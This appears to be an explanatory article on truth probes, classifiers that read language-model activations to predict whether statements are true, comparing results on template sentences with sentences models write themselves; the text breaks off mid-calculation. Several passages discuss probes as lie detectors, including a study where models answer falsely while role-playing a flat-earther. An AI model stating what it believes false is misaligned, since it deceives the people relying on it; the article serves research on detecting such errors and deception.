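# Testing truth probes on statements a language model writes itself

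## What is a truth probe, and what changes when the model writes the test statements?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads or writes text, and predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, which makes errors hard to spot from the text alone. If true and false statements produce different activations, a probe could catch errors that a reader would miss. Truth probes do very well on simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", but they have often done worse on sentences the model wrote itself. The probes could be responding to something other than truth, perhaps to how believable a statement sounds. The tests could also be at fault, because someone has to decide which of the model's sentences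 are true, and that is not always possible with free text.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full arithmetic, but a probe needs only the intermediate vectors, which are called activations.

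Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers. Experimenters usually keep only one vector, taken from one layer at the last token of the statement. They choose the last token because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole statement.

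Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found some direct support for this choice. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the true version about Toronto. Some swaps moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE". As expected, these included swaps at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict, but swaps at the statement's last word and full stop also had this effect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to reading activations at the full stop because "The city of Riga is in Latvia." becomes true at the word "Latvia", and nothing guarantees that the model carries the signal on to the full stop.

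The choice of layer is less settled. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, choose the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the best accuracy in the middle layers. But Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer and found that the best one depends on the task. Probes could detect the truth of statements about cities in early to middle layers, but the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" only much later.

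### Fitting the classifier

Training starts from a set of statements with labels. Write hᵢ for the activation vector of statement i, and yᵢ for its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The commonest probe is logistic regression, which computes

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up", and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible:

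L = −Σ [ yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ)) ].

The loss is large when the probe puts a low probability on the correct label.

The difference-of-means probe needs no search at all. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and takes the arrow from one average to the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with score s(h) = θ · (h − μ),

where μ is the mean of all the training activations. A positive score counts as "true".

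Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true training statements give (2, 1) and (1, 0), and two false ones give (−1, 0) and (−2, −1). The averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), so θ = (3, 1) and μ is zero. A new statement, "Kyoto is a city in Japan", gives (1, −1) and scores 3 − 1 = 2. Another, "Kyoto is a city in Chile", gives (0.5, −0.5) and scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Both scores are positive, so the probe classes both statements as true, although the second is false.

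Logistic regression fitted to the same four points would use only the first number, because that direction leaves the widest gap between the nearest true and false points. Marks and Tegmark regard this as a weakness because the widest gap need not lie along the direction in which truth varies. When they pushed activations along each probe's direction to flip the model's true-or-false answers, the difference-of-means direction worked best in seven of eight conditions.

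For plain classification, the type of probe seems to matter little, and the training statements matter much more. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network called SAPLMA. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared that network with a linear version, and the two scored within 0.01 AUC (explained below) of each other in all twelve comparisons.

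### Scoring it

A probe with 4,096 weights can separate a few hundred training statements by accident, so a good score on them doesn't show that it detects truth. Experimenters therefore test the probe on statements held out of training. Holding out a random sample guards against memorising, but not against a probe that has picked up something peculiar to one topic, so Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. Accuracy can fall sharply on data unlike the training set. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of held-out examples from the same benchmark correctly, but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

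Those percentages are accuracies, meaning the share of statements that the probe puts on the right side of its threshold. The threshold is the score above which a statement counts as true, and somebody has to choose it. In the Kyoto example, the same probe has 50% accuracy with a threshold of 0 and 100% with a threshold of 1.5. Picking 1.5 after looking at the answers would be cheating, so a fair threshold has to come from other labelled statements.

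AUC avoids the choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one:

AUC = (pairs with the true statement ahead + half the ties) / (all true–false pairs).

An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. The Kyoto statements form one pair, which the probe ranks in the right order, so their AUC is 1 even though the accuracy at threshold 0 is 50%. A probe applied to a new kind of text can fail in the same way if its scores all shift up or down but still rank the statements well.

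A high AUC can also make a probe look more reliable than it is. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a median AUC of 0.96 for one truth probe across 15 models. When the threshold was set so that only 1% of false statements scored above it, the median share of true statements above it was one half. The second figure is more informative for someone who wants to rely on individual verdicts.

Two checks help to show what a probe's score means. Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones and fitted the same probes to its activations. AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original score did not come from the probes alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe's score with a "floor", the score a classifier reaches from the input text alone. If the wording is enough to predict the answer, a high probe score is weak evidence about what the model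 computes.

Perplexity measures the text, not the probe. It captures how unexpected a passage is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) ).

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, treat low perplexity as a sign that a text is plausible to the model, though people may judge differently. Perplexity is a rough measure of plausibility because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. Averaging over tokens mostly corrects for length but doesn't correct for rare words, so a true sentence about an obscure town can have a high perplexity just because the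 town's name is rare.

### Where the test sentences come from

Most truth-probe research uses template statements, which are sentences made by putting a right or wrong value into a fixed pattern. Azaria and Mitchell generated statements from tables for five of their six topics. For example, hydrogen's row contains the atomic number 1, which gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they took the value from another row at random, which gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two values matched, they drew again.

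Marks and Tegmark constructed their statements more carefully. For "The city of [city] is in [country]", they kept only cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise, a sentence ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the word. For a set of Spanish translations, the first author checked the words by hand and deleted those with more than one good English equivalent.

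They took this care to find out whether a model has one internal representation of truth that holds across topics. A probe's mistake on a hard statement wouldn't help answer that question, since the model might not have learned the fact. So they used statements that the models very probably could judge, and restricted "truth" to factual truth, leaving aside insincere opinions and deliberately wrong answers given on instruction. They acknowledge that with uncontroversial statements, nobody can tell whether a probe detects truth or what people commonly believe.

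Servedio and colleagues list further drawbacks, one of which is that some patterns are easier than others. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of many countries. At least on the easiest material, there is little left to improve. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports AUCs of 0.998 or more on pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "Berlin".

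### What a label stands for

The label on a test statement can represent what is true, what the model has learned, or what annotators agree on. For "The city of Paris is in France", all three are the same, so it doesn't matter which one the experimenter meant.

Whether a statement is true can easily differ from what the model has learned about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but the model may not have learned that, because its training text may never have mentioned Bissau. A probe used for fact-checking should track whether statements are true, while a probe used as a lie detector should track what the model has learned. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore be scored as wrong against a map whenever the model had learned something false.

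One way around this is to test only on questions where the model's belief matches the facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's "default belief" as the stance it states consistently when acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions where the assistant's answer did not match the facts. This gives a clean test, but it leaves out the model's sincere errors, which are the ones a fact-checking tool would most need to catch.

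Using human annotators makes their judgment the standard. CommonClaim is a collection of statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. Marks and Tegmark used only those the labellers agreed on. One of these is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true, which a botanist would accept but a cook might not. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) asked three annotators to mark passages in a model's output that a supplied source did not support, and used the majority label. Before the vote, the annotators' agreement was between 0.39 and 0.55 across three tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their labels also measured support rather than truth, and a true sentence can lack support in the source.

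### When the model does the writing

A model-written statement is one that the probed model produced freely. CommonClaim does not quite qualify when LLaMA-2 is the probed model, because GPT-3 wrote the sentences. The first change is that the wording is no longer fixed. Free sentences vary in length, make several claims at once, hedge, and refer back to earlier text. The last token may then be far from the word that made the sentence false, which strengthens the objection about Riga.

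The false statements also differ. A random table row can supply a wrong value that no competent model would write, whereas a model's own errors are continuations to which it gave a fair amount of probability. Azaria and Mitchell describe three ways these errors arise. First, a model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Once it has written that Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town, is in "the republic of", "Morocco" no longer fits, because Morocco is a kingdom, but "Niger" does. Second, a sentence may have many correct endings and few wrong ones, so that a single wrong ending is more likely than any one of the correct endings. Third, models usually sample from their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, so some errors occur by chance.

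Statements the model writes freely are also harder to label, because someone has to work out whether each one is true after it is written, whereas a template's label is known in advance. Some sentences may be too vague or too dependent on context to be labeled true or false. Servedio and colleagues partly solve this problem by asking the model questions from an existing collection with known answers.

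Last, the experimenter has to decide when to record the activations. While a model writes, its activations depend on the prompt and on everything written so far. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the experimenter can record them afterward, since running the same prompt and text through the model again reproduces them. Running the sentence alone does not, because the earlier context is missing.

A truth probe can still work when the text around a statement changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain sentences to held-out ones in a chat format, where it reached an AUC of 0.92 on one model and 0.99 on another. But the experimenters had supplied those sentences. Von Klinski and colleagues observe that in tests like this, the model reads a statement placed in the user's turn, and it remains unclear whether the model would ever state it.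 They had three models write the answers themselves, some as an ordinary assistant and some in a role such as a flat-earther. In one test, they put the assistant's true answers into the flat-earther's conversation, so the activations came from the model rereading a sentence it had written in a different context.

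## What did the first test on model-written sentences find?

In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a truth probe mostly on template statements, then tested it on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta. The probe classified 56% to 64% of those sentences correctly, depending on the layer. It had reached 81% on template statements about cities. Accuracy did fall at some layers, but by less than the gap between those figures, and 245 sentences are too few to show much about why.

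### The SAPLMA classifier

Azaria and Mitchell based the experiment on the idea that a model needs some internal record of whether the last sentence was true in order to predict well what comes next. For example, a model is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by moving on to other planets. They reasoned that a classifier might be able to read this internal record.

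Their classifier, SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"), takes the 4,096 activations from one layer of the language model and passes them through three small layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to a single output between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 counts as "true". Azaria and Mitchell did not know which of the model's 32 layers would work best. They expected early layers to handle low-level features of the text and the last layer mainly to help choose the next token, so they tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Researchers still use SAPLMA as a baseline for newer error detectors, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *EnsemHalDet* (2026).

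The training set had 6,084 sentences: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about scientific facts. The scientific facts came from ChatGPT rather than from tables. It wrote a list of well-known facts, such as "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain", and then the opposite of each one. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned.

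A network of this shape has about 1.1 million weights, so it might memorise its training sentences. Azaria and Mitchell tested this by shuffling the labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn except the individual sentences. The network's accuracy on its training sentences was then 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the correct labels. Most of what it learned from the correct labels therefore came from some pattern in the activations.

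### How it did on template topics

For each topic, Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on the other five and averaged accuracy over three training runs that started from different random weights. With OPT-6.7b, layer 20 had the highest average accuracy across the topics, 71.0%. Accuracy was 81% on both cities and companies, 73% on inventions and 68% on scientific facts, but only 62% on elements and 61% on animals. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that OPT's training text covers cities and companies much better than elements and the less common animals. With LLaMA-2-7b, a stronger model, accuracy at the best layer (the 16th) averaged 83.0% and was 92% on cities.

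The comparison methods did only slightly better than guessing. A classifier of the same design reached 54% accuracy with vectors from BERT, an older language model used here only to represent the text. Azaria and Mitchell also gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it whether the next statement was true, which gave 54% as well. Comparing a statement's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" gave 56%. So OPT's activations contained information about truth that its answers did not show.

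### 245 sentences from OPT-6.7b

Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside the training set and let it write the next sentence. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so no error could come from an unlucky random draw. They removed output that made no factual claim, such as "I'm not familiar with the Japanese versions of the games", and kept 245 sentences.

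Three human judges checked each sentence by searching the web, and the majority decided the label. The judges called 119 of the 245 sentences (48.6%) true. In the first version of the paper, Azaria and Mitchell remark that the model often produced false information even though it always chose the most probable token.

The judges agreed with each other 97.82% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.9566. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

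κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With true and false labels almost evenly split, two judges who guessed would agree about half the time, so κ ≈ (0.978 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.956. When one of the three judges dissents on a sentence, two of the three pairs of judges disagree. Average agreement of 97.82% therefore means that the judges split on about 8 sentences and were unanimous on the other 237.

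Azaria and Mitchell then trained SAPLMA on all six topics, 14 times for each layer, and applied it to the new sentences. They recorded the activations for each sentence separately. For longer answers, they suggested subtracting the activations recorded after the previous sentence, but did not try it.

The table gives their results for OPT-6.7b. The last two columns come from a second analysis with a different threshold.

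| Layer | Accuracy, average of template topics | Accuracy, OPT's sentences | AUC, OPT's sentences | Tuned threshold | Accuracy with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 55.7% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 60.3% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 61.3% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 69.9% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 63.6% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 61.9% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 70.5% |

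Azaria and Mitchell found these accuracies disappointing. They had expected OPT's own sentences to resemble its training text, and so to score about as well as the sentences on cities and companies. But those were the two easiest topics. Compared with the template average across all six topics, the drop varied widely by layer, from about 11 points at layer 20 and 9 or 10 at layer 16 to only 1.5 at layer 28. At layer 28, the probe did better on OPT's sentences than on elements (59%) or animals (58%). The comparison is not quite even, because the probe had trained on five topics for the template figures and on six for OPT's sentences.

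The comparison methods did no better than before. Asking OPT directly gave 50% or 51% accuracy. BERT's vectors gave 51% accuracy and an AUC of 0.60, so the wording alone carried a little information about which sentences were true. SAPLMA's best AUC was much higher, at 0.76.

Azaria and Mitchell also gave the sentences to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in batches of 30 and asked it to mark each one true or false. Its answers matched the human labels on 84.4% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.69. GPT-4 received only the text, and it had far more factual knowledge than OPT, so a probe on OPT could not be expected to match its score. Its answers differed from the judges' labels on about 38 sentences, and some of those human labels may be wrong.

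### Too many sentences called true

SAPLMA classified roughly 70% of the sentences as true, although the judges had labeled fewer than half true. Azaria and Mitchell do not say which layer this figure describes. If it describes layer 28, the probe would have classified about 172 sentences as true and, given its accuracy, about 156 sentences correctly. Together, these totals imply that it classified as true about 101 of the 119 true sentences and 71 of the 126 false ones. It would then have been right on 85% of the true sentences but only 44% of the false ones.

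The AUC was better than the accuracy, which suggested that the threshold was too low for this text. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold and tested it on the remaining 70%. The best thresholds averaged between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the layer, and accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points, to between 65% and 71%. They also argue for a strict threshold because wrongly flagging a true sentence does less harm than passing a false one.

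SAPLMA's weights never depended on labelled OPT sentences, but the new threshold did, so 71% is the accuracy the probe can reach with a few dozen labelled examples of the kind being tested. The new threshold also may not suit other text. Elsewhere in the paper, Azaria and Mitchell list layer 28's scores for 17 short sentences, ten of them true. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies 16 correctly. Its only error is to reject "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which contains a rare word for a basketball player. With the threshold of 0.88 that suited OPT's sentences, it would also reject "The world is round and rotates" (0.62), "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" (0.64) and two other true sentences, leaving only 12 correct.

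### Two conjectures

Azaria and Mitchell offer two explanations for the low accuracy. One is that SAPLMA classifies any plausible sentence as true, which they infer from the large share of sentences it classified that way. The other is that truth is less clearly defined in open text than in template statements, even when human judges agree on a label.

They give two examples of statements whose truth is unclear, though all three judges had labelled both false. They point out that "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" is true in winter. "Brink is a river" is odd because "brink" can mean a river bank, though it is not the name of a river. They do not report SAPLMA's scores for either sentence, so neither example shows that unclear truth caused an error.

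The experiment tested neither conjecture. Testing the first would require measuring how plausible each sentence is and checking whether the probe's errors follow that measure. Azaria and Mitchell also leave open whether they mean plausible to people or to OPT. Greedy decoding builds a sentence from the tokens that OPT rated most probable, so even the false sentences were fairly plausible to OPT, even if not to people. Azaria and Mitchell do show that SAPLMA's output is not simply the probability of the sentence. "The Earth is flat" was the most probable of the 17 short sentences, and the probe gave it a score of 0.03. But OPT's training data probably contained this famous falsehood many times along with its correction, so a false sentence about an obscure town would be a harder test.

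Testing the second conjecture would require picking out the unclear sentences and scoring the probe without them. Azaria and Mitchell instead say the higher threshold "somewhat confirms" that truth is more subjective in the generated sentences. This support seems weak, because a higher threshold shows only that the probe's outputs run high compared with the labels. Unclear truth could produce that pattern if the judges tended to mark doubtful sentences false, as they did with Lima and Brink, but so could plausible falsehoods or a change in wording. The classifier that used BERT's vectors needed the highest threshold of all, 0.94, so whatever pushed the scores up was not peculiar to OPT's activations.

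### How much can 245 sentences show?

A different set of 245 sentences would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n of them:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For layer 28, the standard error is √(0.636 × 0.364 / 245) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 58% to 70%. For the tuned threshold, only about 171 test sentences remained, and the standard error is about 3.5 points. These figures assume the sentences are independent. If OPT wrote several about the same city, the real uncertainty is larger. Miller found that allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3 on three existing benchmarks.

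Some of the findings hold despite this. The standard error of the best AUC is also about 0.03, by a standard approximation, so 0.76 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The fall from 71.0% to 60.3% at layer 20 is more than three standard errors, but the 1.5-point fall at layer 28 is only half a standard error.

The change of best layer is much less certain. The 20th layer did best on template topics, and the 28th did best on OPT's sentences. Azaria and Mitchell call this "somewhat perplexing" and have no explanation. They report that layer 28 differed significantly from every other layer, by a t-test at the 5% level. This test compares the gap between two layers with the variation among repeated training runs. But all 14 runs for a layer used the same 245 sentences, and with enough runs even a gap of one sentence would become significant. The test therefore shows that the gap would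 probably remain after retraining on the same data, but not that layer 28 would be best again on new sentences.

The choice of data usually affects results more than the starting weights do. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, retrained models on five tasks 200 times for each source of randomness. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. On the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling was close to what the standard-error formula predicts.

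Every layer's probe was tested on the same sentences, so two probes should be compared by counting the sentences that only one of them classified correctly. The gap between layers 28 and 32 is 1.8 points, or about four sentences. Even if the probes differed on only four sentences, all in layer 28's favour, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. If they differed on more, the evidence would be weaker. The gap between layers 28 and 16 is 8 points, or about 20 sentences, and would be significant unless the probes differed on more than about 40% of the set. The later layers probably beat the middle one on sentences like these, but the order among the later layers is uncertain.

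### The 2025 reproduction

Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment two years later. The original code was not public, but Azaria and Mitchell supplied it on request. It showed that SAPLMA reads the activations at the last token, which the paper had left vague. Because the code drew the false template statements at random without a fixed seed, Servedio and colleagues could not regenerate them exactly, so they used the published statements instead. They trained 20 probes for each layer.

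Every SAPLMA accuracy was within 2.2 points of the original. On OPT's sentences, accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 64.1% and AUC from 0.68 to 0.77. With tuned thresholds, accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 72.6%. On the template topics, layer 20 was again the best for OPT, averaging 71.1%.

On OPT's sentences, the top two layers were nearly tied, with layer 28 at 64.10% and layer 32 at 64.06%, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had found a significant gap between them. Layer 32 was slightly ahead on AUC (0.772 against 0.769) and with tuned thresholds (72.6% against 72.0%). Layers 16 and 20 again came last. Servedio and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the layers did not change, but that is too strong for the top two layers on these sentences.

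This reproduction makes an error in the original calculations unlikely, but it used the same 245 sentences with the same labels, so any peculiarity of that set affects both studies equally. In both studies, OPT-6.7b was also the only model tested on its own sentences from this set, and it was the weaker of the two models on template statements. New sentences and other models are needed to find out whether the weakness is general.

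## Do later studies find the same weakness?

Later studies disagree. Servedio and colleagues reproduced the SAPLMA experiment, then built two harder test sets. The probes classified fewer than 60% of sentences correctly on the set that the probed models wrote themselves. In the same year, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes on long model-written answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) and reached an AUC of 0.87, or 0.90 when they also adjusted the model. The two studies use different models, score different pieces of text and, probably most importantly, choose questions differently.

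### Template statements with plausible errors

Many of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could reject these just by detecting that they are odd. Servedio and colleagues therefore used the probed model's own perplexity scores to find better errors:

1. They put the right value, and every other value in the table, into the sentence pattern.
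2. They computed the probed model's perplexity for each resulting sentence.
3. If the true sentence was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact, on the assumption that the model had not learned it.
4. They kept only false sentences with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
5. They drew one of these at random, from at most ten, favouring low perplexity.

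The last step favors low-perplexity sentences only slightly. Each sentence gets a weight of e^(−r), where r is its perplexity rescaled to between 0 and 1 across all candidates, so the weights range only from 0.37 to 1. Most of the selection happens in step 4. For Llama 2 7B, the procedure replaced "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" with "Tantalum has the symbol Tm".

The new set covers five topics, leaving out scientific facts, and has about 1,600 sentences for each model. At layer 16 of Llama 2, SAPLMA had averaged 83% accuracy on the original data. On the new set, it averaged 74.5% after training on the original statements and 76.9% after training on the new ones. The accuracy of the probe trained on the original statements fell only from 92% to 89% on cities, but from 79% to 58% on animals. With only 116 animal sentences, the standard error is nearly 5 points, but the drop is still too large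 to put down to chance. With OPT-6.7b, average accuracy at layer 20 fell from 72% to 65% on the same five topics.

The probes thus scored 6 to 9 points lower when the errors were more plausible, but still well above guessing. This result is better than it may seem, because the false sentences often had a lower perplexity than the true ones. Step 3 is less convincing as a test of what a model has learned. Servedio and colleagues found that models give some values a low perplexity whatever the subject, so a true sentence that ends in one of these values could pass even if the model had never learned the fact.

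### Questions the model gets right about half the time

Servedio and colleagues had the models write the sentences for their second set. They drew on TriviaQA, a benchmark of questions from 14 quiz websites, and showed each model ten examples of questions answered in a full sentence. The model then answered each new question ten times, with random sampling. They removed very short and repeated answers, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to mark each remaining answer right or wrong against the benchmark's reference answers.

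They then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly roughly 40% to 60% of the time. They reasoned that a model that is nearly always wrong probably hasn't learned the fact, while a mixture of right and wrong answers suggests that it has learned the fact but sometimes fails to produce it. This also balances the set, which includes true and false statements about the same fact. Llama 2, for example, wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". The final sets hold about 5,000 sentences for each model, 20 times as many as Azaria and Mitchell had.

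The probes were trained on answers to questions from 13 of the websites and tested on answers from the 14th. Average accuracy was 56% to 59% for Llama 2, depending on the layer, and 56% to 58% for OPT. With 5,000 independent sentences, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. Even if dependence between answers to the same question tripled that error, 59% would be clearly above guessing, but it is far too low to be useful.

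Tuning the threshold raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points in Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, but here it lowered average accuracy slightly at almost every layer. The one apparent gain, from 55.5% to 58.7% at OPT's layer 16, looks like a copying error. The 14 individual results for that layer average 54.1%, and 58.7% is Llama 2's figure for the same layer.

Servedio and colleagues' examples for Llama 2 show how much wording can matter. The probe gave the true sentence "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a score of 0.79, but gave the same fact only 0.49 when the sentence began with the milk. The false version with cow's milk scored 0.85. For South Korea's first Grand Prix, the correct year scored highest, at 0.31 against 0.29 and 0.18, but all three sentences fell below the threshold, a problem that a single threshold for all questions can't fix.

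Servedio and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other benchmarks and got even lower scores. On the models' answers to TruthfulQA, accuracy was between 48% and 54%. Liu and colleagues had reached 82% on that benchmark, but they used the right and wrong answers supplied with it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* likewise reports at least 80% on TruthfulQA for three newer models. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, most of Servedio and colleagues' results were also near 50%, although the test sets had at most 224 sentences.

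These failures do not prove that the activations lack the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that fails even though a linear classifier can recover the truth from the activations. The probe's training examples did not separate what was true from the answer the model was supposed to give.

### Long answers, scored one entity at a time

Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag a model's errors as it writes. They collected more than 20,000 prompts that call for long, factual answers, such as requests for biographies, legal cases and citations, and asked the model for as many specific details as possible. They then had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the entities in each answer, meaning the names, dates, places and citations. An entity counted as hallucinated, or made up, if the search contradicted it or found too little support. Some of these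 labels are wrong.

The basic probe is a logistic regression at a layer 95% of the way through the model. It scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Training pushes the probe to give a high score to at least one token in each hallucinated entity, because the error may be in a single token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

A second version adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers and trained together with the probe. Because adapters change the activations, this version's results describe a lightly retrained model, and only the linear results describe the original.

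The table gives AUCs, the chance that a hallucinated entity scores higher than a supported one. HealthBench is a set of medical prompts that the probes were not trained on. MATH has no entities, so the probe scored whole solutions instead. Token entropy, the comparison method, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Test data | 8B, entropy | 8B, linear probe | 8B, adapters | 70B, entropy | 70B, linear probe | 70B, adapters |
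|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (solutions) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The models are Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. On long answers, the probes beat entropy by a wide margin. The MATH result is perhaps the most surprising, because the probes were trained only on entities. But Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes ready for use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities in LongFact answers, the 70B model's linear probe detects 65% of the hallucinated ones, and the version with adapters detects 72%.

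They also tested whether linear probes on the 8B model work on long answers when trained on short ones, and vice versa. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the short-answer probes on TriviaQA. Probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind the long-answer probes on long answers, however many training examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers take much less work to label.

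Two later studies built on the same prompts. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports AUCs of 0.90 for a linear probe and 0.95 for a small neural network on Qwen2.5 7B. These figures may be unreliable, because the accuracy and AUC columns are identical to four digits.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to hallucinate less. One probe finds entities in the model's answer and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the second probe flags an entity, the model has to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote, and further probes score its response. Training the model on those scores, and choosing the best of 32 responses at each step, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Ten of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors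 initially. The rest came from retractions and corrections, including their effect on the text that followed. This is indirect evidence that the probes work on a newer model's own writing, because they determined when the model reconsidered what it had written.

### What could explain the gap?

Part of the gap comes from comparing accuracy with AUC, but most of it remains when both results are put on the same scale. If there are equally many true and false sentences, and their scores follow bell curves of equal width with centres d standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d/2) and the AUC is Φ(d/√2). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An accuracy of 59.4%, Llama 2's best average on its TriviaQA answers, then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, and an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%.

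The selection of questions could account for much of it. Imagine a model that knows half the topics in a test and gets 90% of those questions right, but only 10% of the others. Now take a probe that detects only whether the model knows the topic, and gives every answer on a known topic the same high score. Since 90% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones concern known topics, a true answer outscores a false one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. They tie in another 18%, so

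AUC = 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

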